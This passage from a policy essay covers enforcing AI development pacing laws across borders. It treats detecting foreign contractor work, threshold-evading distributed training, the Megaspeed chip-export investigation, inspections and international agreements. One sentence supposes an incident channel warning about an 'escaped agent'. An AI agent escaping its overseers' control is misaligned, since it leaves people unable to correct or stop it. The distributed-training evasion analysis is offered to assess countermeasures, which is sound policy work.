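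Subsection 4 covers the subsidiary and the contractor, subsection 5 covers the joint venture, and subsection 1 now covers the gift. A contractor in B can still develop a training method on its own initiative and sell it to the developer in March. Subsection 9 might cover the sale if the two had planned it, but the law does not cover a seller that acted independently.

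## Detecting evasion and enforcing the rule across borders

A foreign contractor may say that it developed a training method on its own initiative when a developer secretly ordered the work. A pacing law treats independent and commissioned work differently, but an agency needs evidence to tell them apart, and much of that evidence will be in the contractor's country.

### What an enforcer has to prove

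Suppose the agency in country A suspects that a developer secretly paid a laboratory in country B to do research with a new frontier model during the waiting period. The agency has to prove that the laboratory did the forbidden work and that the developer ordered, funded or controlled it. If the charge is helping someone else avoid the wait, the agency must also prove what the developer knew. Orders and payments usually leave records in A, where the agency can demand them, but the logs of how the laboratory used the model are on servers in B. Knowledge is the hardest to prove, and officials mostly infer it from emails, odd prices and obvious questions the developer never asked.

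How much proof an agency needs depends on the sanction. To convict a company, American prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that it wilfully violated export controls. BIS needs far less proof to put a company on the Entity List, which restricts what it can buy. It needs only reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company poses a significant risk to American security or foreign policy interests. A government that can't reach the evidence abroad will therefore often restrict a foreign company long before it can convict anyone.

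### Records, checks and witnesses

Money is often the easiest part of a training run to trace. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip per hour, renting 5,000 H100s for 60 days costs $18 million (5,000 × 1,440 hours × $2.50) and provides about 10^25 FLOP. An auditor in A who finds an unexplained $18 million payment to a company in B can estimate the largest run it could have bought. But the same sum could have paid for running a model to answer customers' questions, so the auditor still needs the cloud provider's usage records or a witness. If the partner paid for the run with its own money, no payment will appear in the developer's accounts.

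A cloud provider knows how many chips each customer used and for how long, and it can ask who owns the customer. The American remote access rule relies heavily on such checks. They work better against careless customers than dishonest ones, because a provider can't search a customer's offices and loses revenue by turning customers away.

Chip location records mainly help against smuggling. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes a proposal in which a trusted server sends a chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 km away, which rules out Shanghai but not Johor. The test doesn't address renting, because renting doesn't move any chips. Most chips already in use also lack the features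 the test requires.

Whistleblowers can reveal what people knew and intended, which the other records rarely show. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10–30% of the resulting penalty. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reporting chip export violations. But Rahman acknowledges that one country's programme can't easily reach insiders at a foreign government's project. Even at a private laboratory, an employee in B who reports a violation may risk prosecution under local secrecy law.

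An agency's auditors could also work backwards from the finished model, asking the developer to document where each major improvement came from. If a new training method appears in the code with no earlier experiments behind it, the developer should be able to explain how it got there.

### Training spread over many sites

Monitoring is easier when training takes place in one large building. Newer techniques let separate sites each train a copy of a model and exchange updates only occasionally, over ordinary internet connections. A developer could then keep every site below the size at which a regulator requires registration. Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, simulated this approach against the strictest registration threshold yet proposed, 16 H100s or their equivalent per site. The American remote access rule sets a threshold nearly 50 times higher.

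The simulated developer could exceed every compute threshold now in law. The hardware would cost about $31 million for the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and about $3.8 billion for California's 10^26. The paper's figures suggest that the resulting models would be weaker than current frontier models, although Rahman concludes that they could be as capable. Small sites have too little memory for large models, so the developer has to train a small model for much longer than is efficient. After adjusting for this, Rahman finds that an ordinary data centre could use 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to match the model trained on $3.8 billion of hardware. That is about the estimated training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, although better methods would now produce a more capable model with the same compute.

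The simulation also extrapolates far beyond published training runs. The largest published model trained with this family of techniques used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/200 of California's threshold. Rahman considers the finding that distributed training can cross the legal thresholds robust, but regards the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP as very uncertain.

Rahman rated six countermeasures by how well they would work against private developers and against governments:

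| Countermeasure | Against private developers | Against governments | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Registering sites by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

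These are one researcher's judgements, and nobody has tried the measures against a real operation of this kind. Still, the reasoning behind the first four, which Rahman recommends, is fairly convincing. Spreading out a run takes more chips, premises and staff, which gives investigators more chances to find it. Counting memory would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run by about half, to roughly $46 million, and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. Purchases worth billions of dollars would also be hard to hide from financial investigators in a market economy.

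The argument is weaker for smaller runs. Without the memory rule, a 10^25 FLOP run needs only a few dozen sites, which a small and loyal team could operate. If those sites are in several countries, each national registry may list only a few small sites that look ordinary.

### The Megaspeed investigation

The most prominent public case of the United States trying to enforce its chip controls against a partner abroad involves Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore. American investigators suspected it of helping Chinese customers get restricted Nvidia chips. By the start of December 2026 nobody had announced charges, and Megaspeed had denied wrongdoing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

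In a joint statement with the Commerce Department, the Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce had opened its inquiry in 2024 after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers together inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

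Press reports add a more troubling account, mostly from unnamed officials. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises the *New York Times* reporting. In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel emailed the investigators to say that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had permitted the contact. They declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them within hours to handle the case "strictly by the book". Later that year, Commerce paused its inquiry at the Justice Department's request.

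The reported facts don't establish that Nvidia’s lawyer caused the Commerce Department to pause its Megaspeed probe, although the headline *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) suggests it. Agencies often step back when prosecutors take over, because parallel interviews can damage a criminal case.

The delay in restricting Megaspeed is harder to explain. BIS only had to show a risk, and after the visit in June 2025, a listing was unlikely to alert the company to an inquiry it didn't already know about. Yet BIS waited another 17 months. Rhodium Group cites reports that Commerce stalled the listing for months even though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others pressed for it. According to Public Trust Tracker, President Trump said of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, "He might have delayed it." Commerce says it has enforced its rules aggressively.

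BIS finally filed the listing on 23 November 2026.

The listing covers Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. They now need a licence for anything subject to American export regulations, which BIS will refuse by default. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not state that any had occurred.

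BIS could evidently spot a suspicious buyer, but it depended on others for much of what followed, including Nvidia for sales records and Singapore for access to the premises. American prosecutors have had more success elsewhere, charging 17 people in six other chip-smuggling investigations. The long wait for a listing looks more like a problem of political will, though the public evidence for that is second-hand. Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings* reports that senior Democrats on two congressional committees have opened an inquiry into the administration's dealings with the company. The inquiry may produce documents. An AI law could make such delays more visible by requiring the agency, within 90 days of an inspection, to impose restrictions or explain to the legislature why it has not.

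### The suspended 50% ownership rule

BIS had to name Megaspeed's subsidiaries one by one because listing a company does not automatically restrict its subsidiaries. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would have changed this by extending the restrictions to any company in which listed companies together hold at least 50%. If two listed companies owned 30% and 25% of a new data centre operator, their combined 55% would bring the operator under the rule.

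The rule was in force for about six weeks. After trade talks with China, the White House suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025). The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it until 10 January 2027.

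BIS gave no reason for choosing two months. On the same day, China's commerce ministry cited the trade talks when it extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American entities, also for two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The matching periods suggest that both governments are using these controls to bargain. A company planning a joint venture therefore has to guess whether the rule will apply when the venture opens.

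While the suspension lasts, a new Megaspeed subsidiary is free of the Entity List restrictions until BIS identifies and lists it, although other chip controls may still apply. Even if BIS revives the rule, it would not cover a sister company set up by Megaspeed's owners, because the rule traces ownership down from a listed company.

### Inspections in another country

A's inspectors need the consent of B's government to search a laboratory in B. Singapore gave such consent for the visit to Megaspeed, but it doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Singapore's police and customs had opened their own investigation in February 2025 into suspected false declarations in the purchase of servers, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026).

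That approach is useful to anyone drafting an AI rule. B may have no law against helping A's developers avoid a waiting period, but it almost certainly has a law against fraud. If A's developers must get signed statements from their foreign partners, a partner that lies may commit an offence that B's police can investigate. The police may still find too little to prosecute. Singapore's police found no offence by Alice Huang, though they warned her and barred her from returning, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The investigation of Megaspeed continues.

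Without B's consent, A's agency has to work through companies in its jurisdiction. BIS got Nvidia's sales records this way. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can make American cloud companies hand over customer data the companies control, even if it is stored abroad. The European Commission can require providers of models on the EU market to give the Commission's evaluators access over a network, and can fine those that refuse. None of these powers applies to a laboratory in B that uses local suppliers and sells nothing in A.

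Governments can also be pressured into allowing inspections. Since October 2022, BIS's policy has been to put a company on a list of unverified buyers if the host government prevents an inspection for 60 days, and to move it towards the Entity List after another 60. Congress made a stronger threat in 2020 by passing a law to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges unless American inspectors could examine their auditors. China agreed in August 2022, and the inspectors examined two audit firms in Hong Kong that autumn. An AI regulator could similarly make access to its market conditional on inspections, if the market is large enough to matter to the developer.

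Two AI regulators could examine a shared project together more easily than intelligence overseers can, because the third-party rule does not bind them and each could require the companies to waive confidentiality before the project starts. A's regulator would check the orders and payments while B's checked the chips, logs and staff. Both would need legal authority to exchange what they found, including trade secrets, and would have to agree in advance on who could use it in court.

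The Megaspeed case suggests that sharing information can be harder than arranging an inspection. Three months after the joint inspection, Singapore asked the United States for help and, by its own account, received "limited information or assistance". Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in November 2026 that Singapore had not received everything it asked for. American prosecutors may have been protecting a criminal case, but Singapore still lacked full information on where the chips had ended up. The two governments are working on a mechanism that would let the United States do its own enforcement.

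### Whether strict rules drive development abroad

In the three-step game from Lancieri and colleagues' *AI regulation*, whether developers leave to escape strict rules depends heavily on the government's last move. Opponents of such rules argue that enforcement is futile because developers will leave. Suppose that each year, complying with A's law costs a developer $2 billion, operating from B instead would cost it an extra $1 billion, and its sales in A earn $10 billion. If A lets the developer keep selling there after it leaves, moving saves $1 billion a year. If A applies the law to everyone who sells there, the developer must either comply anyway or give up the $10 billion, so it has no reason to leave.

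Companies' warnings are weak evidence of what they will do. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI's later warning about "regulatory arbitrage" was also a prediction that served its interests.

A frontier developer also needs chips, specialised staff and rich customers wherever it goes, so it could not take advantage of lenient law in a small country without advanced chips. American export rules now make moving harder. A developer that moved its headquarters from the United States to Singapore, for example, would lose the exemption for American companies and need an American licence for the advanced chips in its next data centre there.

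Some companies have moved abroad, such as Manus, a Chinese start-up that built an AI agent on other companies' models and shifted its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. When Meta agreed to buy it, China's commerce ministry opened a review, so the move had not put Manus beyond the Chinese government's reach. Manus was also much easier to move than a frontier developer, because it did not train frontier models itself. Chinese developers' use of rented chips abroad is better evidence that strict rules displace work, but those developers moved their training and stayed in China themselves. Other companies have kept products out of a market instead of moving. In 2024, Meta withheld a model from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation.

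The public record thus supports a narrower claim, that strict rules can push particular tasks and products across borders. Separately, foreign rivals could catch up while domestic developers wait, even if nobody moves abroad. If the wait is long, only an agreement with the rivals' governments is likely to prevent this.

### What an international agreement would add

An agreement could require B's government to search its own laboratories, preserve logs and compel witnesses, which A's agency cannot do alone. It could also settle which training runs count and let inspectors visit at short notice. Rahman cites American and Russian nuclear inspections as a precedent. The New START treaty allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year, but both countries stopped inspecting in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Inspectors of AI projects would also have to determine what a chip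 had been computing, which is harder than counting warheads on a missile.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter addresses governments' likely reluctance to accept limits they can't check. It is also some evidence that employees would support monitoring, though signing a letter is much easier than reporting one's employer.

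The United States and China have agreed on far less. In September 2026 the US government announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). An incident channel could carry an urgent warning about an escaped agent, but a limit on training would need inspections or a shared register of chips, and neither government has announced either.

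A country that stays out of an agreement can profit from it. A data centre that rents out 50,000 H100s all year at $2.50 per chip per hour earns about $1.1 billion, and the host country gains tax revenue, some jobs and perhaps early access to the models. These gains grow as other countries join the agreement, because developers looking for a lenient host have fewer to choose from.

Members can reduce the gains from evasion by refusing to sell chips to the host country or buy models trained there. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries outside it, and every UN member eventually joined. Refusing to sell AI chips would work more slowly, since a host that already has 50,000 of them can keep using them for years.

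Singapore's conduct suggests that a host that won't join might still partly cooperate with members. It allowed a joint inspection and is investigating possible fraud, but it declines to enforce American law. The prime minister's stated reason was that Singapore does not want to be "used and abused as a conduit". Other trading centres may share this concern about reputation.
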